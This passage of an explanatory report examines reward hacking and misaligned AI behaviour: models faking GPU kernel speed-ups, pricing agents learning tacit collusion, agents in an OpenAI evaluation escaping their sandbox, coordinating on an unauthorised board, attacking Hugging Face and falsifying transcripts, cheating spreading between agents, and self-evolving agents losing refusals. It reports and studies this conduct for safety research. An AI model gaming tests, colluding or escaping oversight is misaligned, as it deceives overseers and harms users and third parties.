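| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused an answer from before the timing began | 67 | 1.6% |

The largest group, in which systems rounded numbers more coarsely, is also the least clear-cut. Such rounding is a normal way to speed up a neural network, and Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the answers stay within tight limits. There is no similar justification for altering the timer. The count includes only the cases that the checks caught.

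*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) retested seven models on KernelBench's 250 problems in May 2026. Each model had five attempts at every problem, and the fastest correct one counted. Kernels by the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules, but only 0.88 times under stricter ones.

One of GPT-5.5's kernels had an apparent speed-up of 374 times. It was meant to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Every number in the old test was between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always identical to the input, and the kernel returned its input without computing anything. It did this only for inputs of exactly the size used in the test and computed ReLU properly for any other size, so a tester who varied only the size would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes and varied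 the numbers, and they exposed the shortcut by multiplying every number by −1.

Shortcuts explain only part of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88, however. The old benchmark had left off a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication, so it compared the models' code with an artificially slow baseline. On problems that chain several operations together, correcting the baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easiest, the extra tests alone cut it from 1.37 to 1.17. Overall, the extra tests affected 14 per cent of problems and the corrected baseline nearly 24 per cent, with a small overlap. The extra tests also catch ordinary numerical mistakes, so not all of the 14 per cent involved cheating.

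Rules against one shortcut can leave others open. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes an earlier model, AutoTriton, whose developers gave no reward for code that lacked the marker of a real kernel. The model learned to write kernels that had the marker but not use them. About 10 per cent of its output on KernelBench's simplest problems still involved some form of hacking.

These rates measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single estimate. They show that false speed-ups are common enough to distort an average, and that a developer who picks the fastest result is especially likely to pick a false one.

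### Finding the genuine gains

The same kind of search also produces real improvements. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which, like Sakana's system, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator to select among them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. Anyone can verify the new method by expanding the algebra, which shows that it is correct for every possible input, so its success can't be an artefact of the numbers chosen for a test.

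Many of the faster kernels are genuine, though most don't come with a proof. Even under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the problems. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels, from all seven models, that still appeared faster than PyTorch. The two judges agreed in flagging six, and a manual review confirmed four as hacks. Many of the real gains came from fusion. PyTorch normally carries out one operation, writes the result to memory and reads it back for the next. A fused kernel does several operations in one pass, without writing and reading the intermediate results. These gains are real but somewhat overstated, because Zhang and colleagues did not switch on PyTorch's optional compiler, which can do much of this automatically.

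A real speed-up can still bring problems that the objective does not measure. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 per cent had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, and a faster kernel is no use to a developer if it needs more memory than the processor has. KernelBench had not measured memory, so its objective gave memory use no weight, just as the parcel company's staff-hours objective gave no weight to safety checks.

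Physics provides another check. A chip can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so Lin and colleagues compute a minimum running time for each problem:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations ÷ calculation speed) and (data moved ÷ memory speed)

In one example from Lin and colleagues, a kernel has to move 126 megabytes on a chip that can move 8 terabytes a second, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, about 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the estimated minimum runtime. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.03 milliseconds, either the estimate is wrong or the kernel has not done the work. They treat such a result as a reason to investigate. It does not prove cheating, because the estimate does not account for the values in the data, and a legitimate kernel might exploit a pattern in them. The check also misses a kernel that cheats but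 reports a plausible time.

The physical minimum also shows how much faster a kernel could still run. Lin and colleagues score a kernel 0.5 if it matches a reference time and 1 if it reaches the minimum. After the rejections, their agents' best kernels had a median score of 0.73. The agents had improved substantially on ordinary PyTorch code, but few of their kernels were close to the minimum.

Other developers have tried different defences. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach. *CANN Bench* (2026) builds defences against reward hacking into its specification rather than relying only on reviewing scores afterwards. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the original benchmark, adds guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. *Improving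 Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used a simpler procedure to select kernels for 59 problems from Sakana's archive of about 30,000. Its reviewers started with the fastest kernel for each problem. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and checked the next fastest.

Fixed tests remain vulnerable once a system can anticipate them, and Zhang and colleagues admit that this applies to their own tests. Lin and colleagues still require a person to review any kernel before it becomes a new reference. In ordinary software, METR found that an agent's code for a small set of real tasks often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

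### How two pricing programs can keep prices high

Economists worry that pricing programs might learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to and without communicating with each other. The profit from those prices would be real, so it would not disappear under proper measurement the way a false speed-up does.

Suppose the parcel company has one rival, and each lets a program set a high or a low price every day. The company's daily profit depends on both prices, and the rival's table is the same with the roles reversed:

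| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Company charges high | 10 | 2 |
| Company charges low | 13 | 6 |

If they played for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did, so both would charge the low price and earn 6.

Now let each program use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every combination of a situation s, here the two prices charged yesterday, and an action a, its own price today. Each entry estimates the total future profit from that choice. After each day, the program updates the relevant entry:

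new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (today's profit + γ × the best entry for tomorrow's situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ, the discount factor, is 0.95. The program usually picks the price with the higher entry. It sometimes picks at random to learn, but does so less and less often.

At first both programs choose almost at random. Against a random rival, a high price earns an average of 6 and a low price 9.5, so both tables begin to favour the low price. A program that then tries a high price usually earns less, because its rival is charging low. Occasionally, though, both try a high price on the same day, and each earns 10. What happens next depends on the rest of the two tables, but over many days both programs may learn to charge high if yesterday's prices matched and low if they differed.

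Once both programs follow this rule, neither can gain by breaking it. A program that undercuts its rival earns 13 that day. Because the prices differed, both charge the low price the next day and earn 6 each, then return to the high price the day after. With the second day's earnings weighted by 0.95, undercutting is worth 13 + 0.95 × 6 = 18.7 over the two days, while keeping the high price is worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5. The entries for the high price therefore remain higher, and as the random choices die out, the high prices become permanent. The day of low prices works as a punishment, although nobody programmed one and the two programs never exchanged a message.

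Pricing programs set to maximise profit can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, but this is by no means guaranteed. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that it could happen in a simulation where Q-learning programs chose among 15 prices. Profits typically ended 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price in response, and both prices then rose again over several rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) counts this study among the main precedents for current work on what economists call autonomous algorithmic collusion.

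### From simulations to real markets

The obvious objection is that Calvano's programs learned slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds take nearly 1,400 years. At one price a minute they take just under a year, but costs and demand would change in the meantime, and the company would lose money on the random prices the program tries while learning. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a rival unlike the one it had trained against.

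The programs may instead have failed to learn. Two programs that stop experimenting too early may get stuck at high prices that either could profitably undercut. One paper's title calls this "Collusion by mistake". Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedy differs, because a better algorithm would remove the mistake but might strengthen real collusion. Forcing one program to undercut helps distinguish the two, since a program that is stuck should not retaliate. Calvano's programs did retaliate, which counts against a mistake in their case. Their market was still very simple, with stable demand and identical algorithms on both sides.

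Language models largely remove the objection about learning time because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had them set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues also traced part of the effect to the models' concern about starting a price war. The result extended to auctions.

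*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models acting as sellers instead divided up the market, so that each faced less competition in its own products. The sellers chose how much of several products to supply, and the total supply determined the prices.

The sensitivity to wording makes any general estimate less reliable, because a laboratory result may depend on a phrase no real company would use. It also means a company could cause high prices by accident, with an instruction that looks innocent to its managers and to a regulator.

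Evidence from real markets is scarcer. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, looked at German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. This fits the theory, but the economists had to infer from the pattern of price changes which stations had adopted the software, and they could not see how it worked.

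As of October 2026, researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites both *On the fragility of AI agent collusion* and a paper arguing that AI agents should need certification before they make market decisions. Simulations have established that learning programs can keep prices high without an agreement, but nobody has shown how often they do so in shops. An auditor would find this hard to measure, because the company's accounts would be accurate and its instructions might refer only to profit. To recognise it, the auditor would need to know what the price would have been under competition, or be able to lower one seller's price and watch how the others respond.

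## How can training reward a system for leaving its task?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do this. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that traces part of the cause to training, which had sometimes rewarded the models for stepping outside a task.

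### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

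ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Stuck agents began to exchange messages on an improvised board that OpenAI had not authorised. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

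Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to form an independent view. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them, more than half, joined the attack. The agents that used the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

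The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for solutions to the tasks. Models had done something similar before on a smaller scale. NIST notes that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, cut their performance by about 15 per cent. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the July attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They had also read the public paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route.

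OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, though the attack did not improve their scores. An agent that only needs an answer can stop once it has one, but these agents were trying to satisfy a check that existed only in their own reasoning, so they could not tell from anything they obtained whether they had done enough.

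### How a broken task trains the habit

Milder versions of this behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to get past the block. On 12 May, another agent needed a database file that it could not reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

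OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it runs so many that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors always leave some broken. The broken tasks do disproportionate harm because of how reinforcement learning works. In a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. The model then becomes more likely to repeat what it did in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in below-average ones.

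Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If one attempt passes by cheating, the average is 1/8. The cheat is 7/8 above it and each of the others is 1/8 below it, so training makes the cheat more likely and the other attempts less likely, including any in which the model stopped and reported that the task was broken.

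On a task that works, honest attempts can also earn reward. If four of the eight attempts solve it properly and a fifth cheats, the average reward is 5/8 and all five score 3/8 above it. Training reinforces the cheat as strongly as each honest solution, but there are four honest solutions. On a broken task, where honest attempts fail, cheating is the only behaviour this kind of reward can favour.

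OpenAI found several cases of this when it reviewed its training records. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the library, copied it and received a positive reward. Before going ahead, the agent had raised the possibility of a "grading integrity issue" in its written reasoning. In another case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of parts of the system outside its task, changed the time and again received a positive reward.

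Cheating of this kind increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing increased over at least one of them, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with agents that were supposed to work separately. Most of the cheating was simple and consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

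The rise is consistent with reward having taught the models to probe, but does not prove it. Models might also probe more because they become more capable during training. OpenAI claims only that the reinforcement may have contributed. It has not described a comparison run without the faulty rewards, and Wijk and colleagues could not check the history because the training was outside the scope of their investigation. Other tests support the reward explanation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate at which models from several developers exploited flaws in a specification.

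Training had also made the models persistent. They rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and they were more likely to end up on the message board the harder the task was and the longer they could reason about it. OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its public products can, to measure the most the agents could achieve.

### Why the line is hard to draw

OpenAI remarks that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, and that this makes the boundary difficult to draw during training. The same search that found the parcel company's useful van swap also led the system to leave late parcels in the depot. Looking up a known fix in a project's history is good work for a programmer on the job but cheating for a model taking a test of its programming ability. A reward that depends only on whether the code passes is the same in both cases.

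As a remedy, OpenAI proposes grading how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. The new graders would reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Rewarding a model for stopping can discourage cheating, but it can also discourage honest attempts at hard tasks. Suppose a success earns 1 and stopping earns 0.5. On a broken task where cheating works one time in ten, cheating earns 0.1 on average, so training favours stopping. But on a hard task that the model could solve honestly one time in five, trying earns only 0.2 on average, so the model learns to give up there too. To avoid this, the grader must reward stopping only when the task is broken, which requires knowing which tasks are broken. OpenAI's models had made many attempts at the 198 unsolved tasks, but it was impossible to tell from their failures alone which tasks were impossible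 and which were just very hard.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on broken coding tasks can make a model misbehave well beyond coding. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks taken from the company's real training programme. They counted hacking as having begun when it succeeded in more than 2 per cent of attempts, and at around that point misaligned behaviour rose on all six of their other tests. The model became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to attempt sabotage.

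The experiment included a comparison that OpenAI's history lacks. The researchers did a second training run on the same tasks but discouraged hacking, and preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misconduct.

Ordinary safety training, which used conversations, made the model behave well in conversations but left problems when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the other misconduct. The most likely explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to disregard instructions more generally, and that permission to cheat prevents this. If so, particular attention should go to the training cases in which OpenAI's agents raised an objection in their reasoning, dismissed it and collected the reward, because the reward reinforced the dismissal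 as well as the act.

The experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks on which cheating was possible.

Rewarded habits can also pass from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recounts a harmless example. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and other creatures. The models trained with it mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train new ones, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively. Customers could easily notice this habit, but a habit of looking for the answer key is harder to notice.

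### How cheating spreads between agents

A model can also pick up cheating from other agents without any change to its parameters. During the July incident, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part.

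In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He instructed them not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified.

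Agents working alone broke the rule 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent broke the rule. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty record without the sentence.

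Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of the control group, whose record held only honest work. But the agents in these live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. A problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead its teammates to cheat too, so the difference probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat.

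A later experiment avoided this difficulty, because Vaid planted the cheats and varied only their number:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. Rejecting the cheat reduced it but did not remove it. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests two explanations. The word "accepted" may work as permission, which would explain why the label matters. The record also contains working code for a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why agents copy a cheat even after it is rejected.

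A warning from an honest agent helped most if it came early. After reading the same warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent when it did. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 per cent compared with 32). Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, mostly among agents with a cheating neighbour.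 On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid's study is a single-author preprint, and four-fifths of its agents were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use. They also don't apply to every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the version and the task.

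### How often do current models cheat?

The widest current comparison comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. At the launch, Gray Swan (2026) put the lowest rates of reward hacking at between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives rates for individual models over 25 test scenarios:

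| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which follows a TechCrunch report, adds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst, including those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot.

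Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it says it pays for the public ones itself and decides what to report from them. It developed 12 of the tracker's other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models did badly, which is weak evidence against favouritism. The Google figure is for a model in its lighter Flash series, so it should not be taken to represent all of Google's models.

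Twenty-five scenarios is a small number for ranking an industry. If Gray Swan had run each scenario once, one failure would have given a rate of 4 per cent, so a rate of 0.8 per cent implies that it ran each one several times. Repeated runs make the rate for those scenarios more precise, but they don't test a wider range of situations.

How often a model reward hacks can also depend on the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the second set because o3 could see the whole scoring function.

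Other counts measure different things. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. It uses another model to search the records and presents its rates as lower bounds, because that model may miss cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 6 per cent of its 3,607 complaints as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many sessions went without incident, so the 6 per cent is not a failure rate. About four-fifths of the incidents did little or no damage, while 121 caused severe harm.

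NIST noted that in earlier tests on deliberately impossible tasks, more capable models generally cheated more. This pattern does not seem to be fixed, because some of the lowest cheating rates in the tracker now belong to flagship models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on the problem, which may explain the low rates, but the tracker does not measure causes.

### What the incident means

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, speaks of a "loss of control" and has argued for years that a capable machine with a fixed objective will tend to acquire whatever access helps it reach that objective, even without malice. Some of what happened in July fits his argument. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Some took part in experiments even though this risked failing their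 own task. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The records support a weaker version of this reading better than a stronger one. The agents did try to tamper with their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. But OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool the automated graders, and it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Wiener had warned that being able to stop a machine is little use to people who don't know when to stop it. OpenAI could stop the runs, but it began to do so only on 19 July, when an alert led it to investigate, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

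OpenAI describes the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. As evidence, it cites an experiment in which it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software of a customer product. This could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, and the technical report attributes it to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the set-up for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another.

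If the figure holds up, it is reassuring for OpenAI's customers, but the incident happened during testing, where the production set-up doesn't apply because developers deliberately remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability. A hundredfold fall in each agent's rate also doesn't mean a hundredfold fall in harm if agents can help one another. It would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found 14 exposed sets of credentials and posted them for the others.

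The attack was more of an outlier in its scale than in the behaviour behind it. In May, agents working on tasks about spreadsheets and proteins had already improvised ways of communicating and tried to access forbidden resources. OpenAI's own figures show that such behaviour increased over training.

The incident can also be seen as a series of ordinary engineering failures. OpenAI set impossible tasks and connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service. It already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff who investigated an alert advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On this reading, the lesson is to fix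 the tasks, close the security gaps and act on alerts.

All of these failures were real, but one episode suggests that they don't fully explain what happened. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it then knew the agents had been using, and on 7 July it restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, agents had found another way out. Blocking known routes works well when a system gets out by accident, because it isn't searching for another route. Many of the agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task before joining it, so their involvement was not simply accidental.

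Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called the company's July disclosure a public relations announcement first and an admission of fault second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The attack itself is not in doubt, since Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and Wijk and colleagues based their account on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the material.

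Comparisons between models are the best evidence that a system's surroundings don't fully explain whether it cheats. gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same faulty test and the same rule, and both could see the same accepted cheat. gpt-5.6-luna nearly always cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so something in how developers train a model must matter. The surroundings matter too, because a single entry in a shared record raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent with its parameters unchanged.

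OpenAI could measure how much rewarded cheating contributed in July by training two copies of the same model, one with the broken tasks and one with them repaired, and running both on ExploitGym under equally secure conditions. If both copies tried to leave at the same rate, that would strongly support the engineering account. If only the copy trained on the broken tasks tried to leave, repairing the test environment would not remove the cause.

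## What happens when a system keeps changing itself after release?

Training two copies of a model and comparing them is useful only if the model stays the same once people start using it, but a self-evolving agent, like the parcel company's rebuilt scheduler, keeps changing.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) says that agent systems mostly stay fixed after release, and that those that do evolve change only text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from prototypes to deployed systems.

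MetaClaw is a recent framework from four US universities. According to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*, a second model studies each task the agent fails and writes a rule to prevent the mistake. The rule goes straight into the agent's instructions. One such rule is to back up files before deleting them, so these changes can also make an agent safer. MetaClaw also retrains the agent's model when the user is away, and it finds the time by checking the user's Google calendar for meetings.

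### The update rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one round of change as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is the whole agent, including its model, memory, tools and workflow. The trajectory τ is the record of what the agent saw and did during a task. The feedback r might be a customer's rating, a test result or the agent's own assessment of its work. The update procedure f takes all three and produces θ′, the agent that starts the next task. After a hundred tasks, the agent has gone through a hundred updates, each building on the one before.

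Designers choose f to maximize the agent's total utility over many tasks, where utility usually means performance. Willingness to refuse a harmful request normally doesn't count towards utility, just as safety checks didn't count towards the parcel company's staff-hours objective. Unlike those checks, refusals can disappear even if they don't reduce performance, because an update may weaken them by accident and nothing in the objective would restore them.

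Shao and colleagues call harmful change of this kind misevolution, and it can happen without an attacker. They looked for it separately in each of the four parts.

### How an agent learns to give refunds

Suppose the parcel company's service agent stores every conversation with the customer's rating out of five, and looks up similar conversations before it replies. Ten customers with broken parcels have asked for refunds, received them and given an average rating of 4.8. Forty others have asked where their parcel was, received a correct answer and given an average of 3.9. The next customer also asks where her parcel is. Because the stored conversations with refunds have higher ratings, the agent offers her a refund. She gives a 5, and the agent stores this conversation and its rating too.

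The agent's inference was poor because the ten refunds went to people with broken parcels and showed nothing about anyone else. As it gives more refunds, the evidence for its rule improves, because most people like being given money. The lasting fault is in the rating, which leaves out what the refund costs the company.

Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent of this sort for 100 rounds, using the model Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Ten queries are too few to measure the change precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

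A larger test covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and ratings that made a bad choice look successful, then gave seven models a new query along with the history. The models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the history. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The test shows how easily a misleading memory can sway a model, but not how often an agent's real memory would be misleading.

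The coding agent in their best-known test built its own memory. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model specialised in programming, and spent three rounds fixing bugs in SWE-bench, a standard set of real software problems. After each round it summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those summaries:

| | Without memory | With memory |
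|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25 per cent of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Its parameters were the same with and without memory, and its experience came from ordinary bug fixing. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely on past experience without examining it. The longer prompt may also have weakened the refusals regardless of its content, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule that out.

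### Changes to the model, tools and workflow

When a model trains itself, it seems to become less safe gradually. Absolute-Zero has one model alternate between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The models became less safe over the run, even though the invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it got wrong, refused harmful instructions before its training but carried them out afterwards. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

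These models are small by current standards, and some of the Absolute-Zero runs started from base versions, which usually have had little safety training to lose. The tests also don't show whether training a model on tasks it invents harms it more than the same amount of ordinary coding practice would.

To test the tools that agents write for themselves, the researchers gave each agent two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless and led the agent to write a small program, which it could keep. In the second, using that program carelessly would be a security risk. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these cases the program itself was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer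 records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify a patient.

Some of this is ordinary bad programming that a model could produce without self-evolution. But an agent that keeps its tools can repeat the same mistake in every later task that uses them.

Agents also adopted other people's code too readily. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular public projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each one into a tool. No model refused more than 27 samples (7.3 per cent), and two models refused only one each.

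To study changes in workflow, the researchers used AFlow, which tries different arrangements of steps and keeps those that do best on programming problems. It began with a single step that wrote an answer, and after 20 rounds it had settled on writing three answers and choosing among them. After this seemingly harmless change, refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful harmful answers rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The researchers found that the choosing step tended to select more detailed answers, which can be more harmful when the request is harmful.

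Another reason may be that the agent refuses only when all three attempts refuse. If each attempt independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, the agent would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests, which is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. In reality, three attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so the choosing step's preference for detail probably matters as well.

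### Partial remedies

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each part. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training, told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, told them to assess outside code before adopting it, and added a safety instruction to the step that chose among answers.

| Part | What they measured | After self-evolution | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
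| Model | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory, coding agent | Refusals of harmful requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, seven models | Choices against the user's or company's interests | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of malicious code | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 5.6% | 13.1% |

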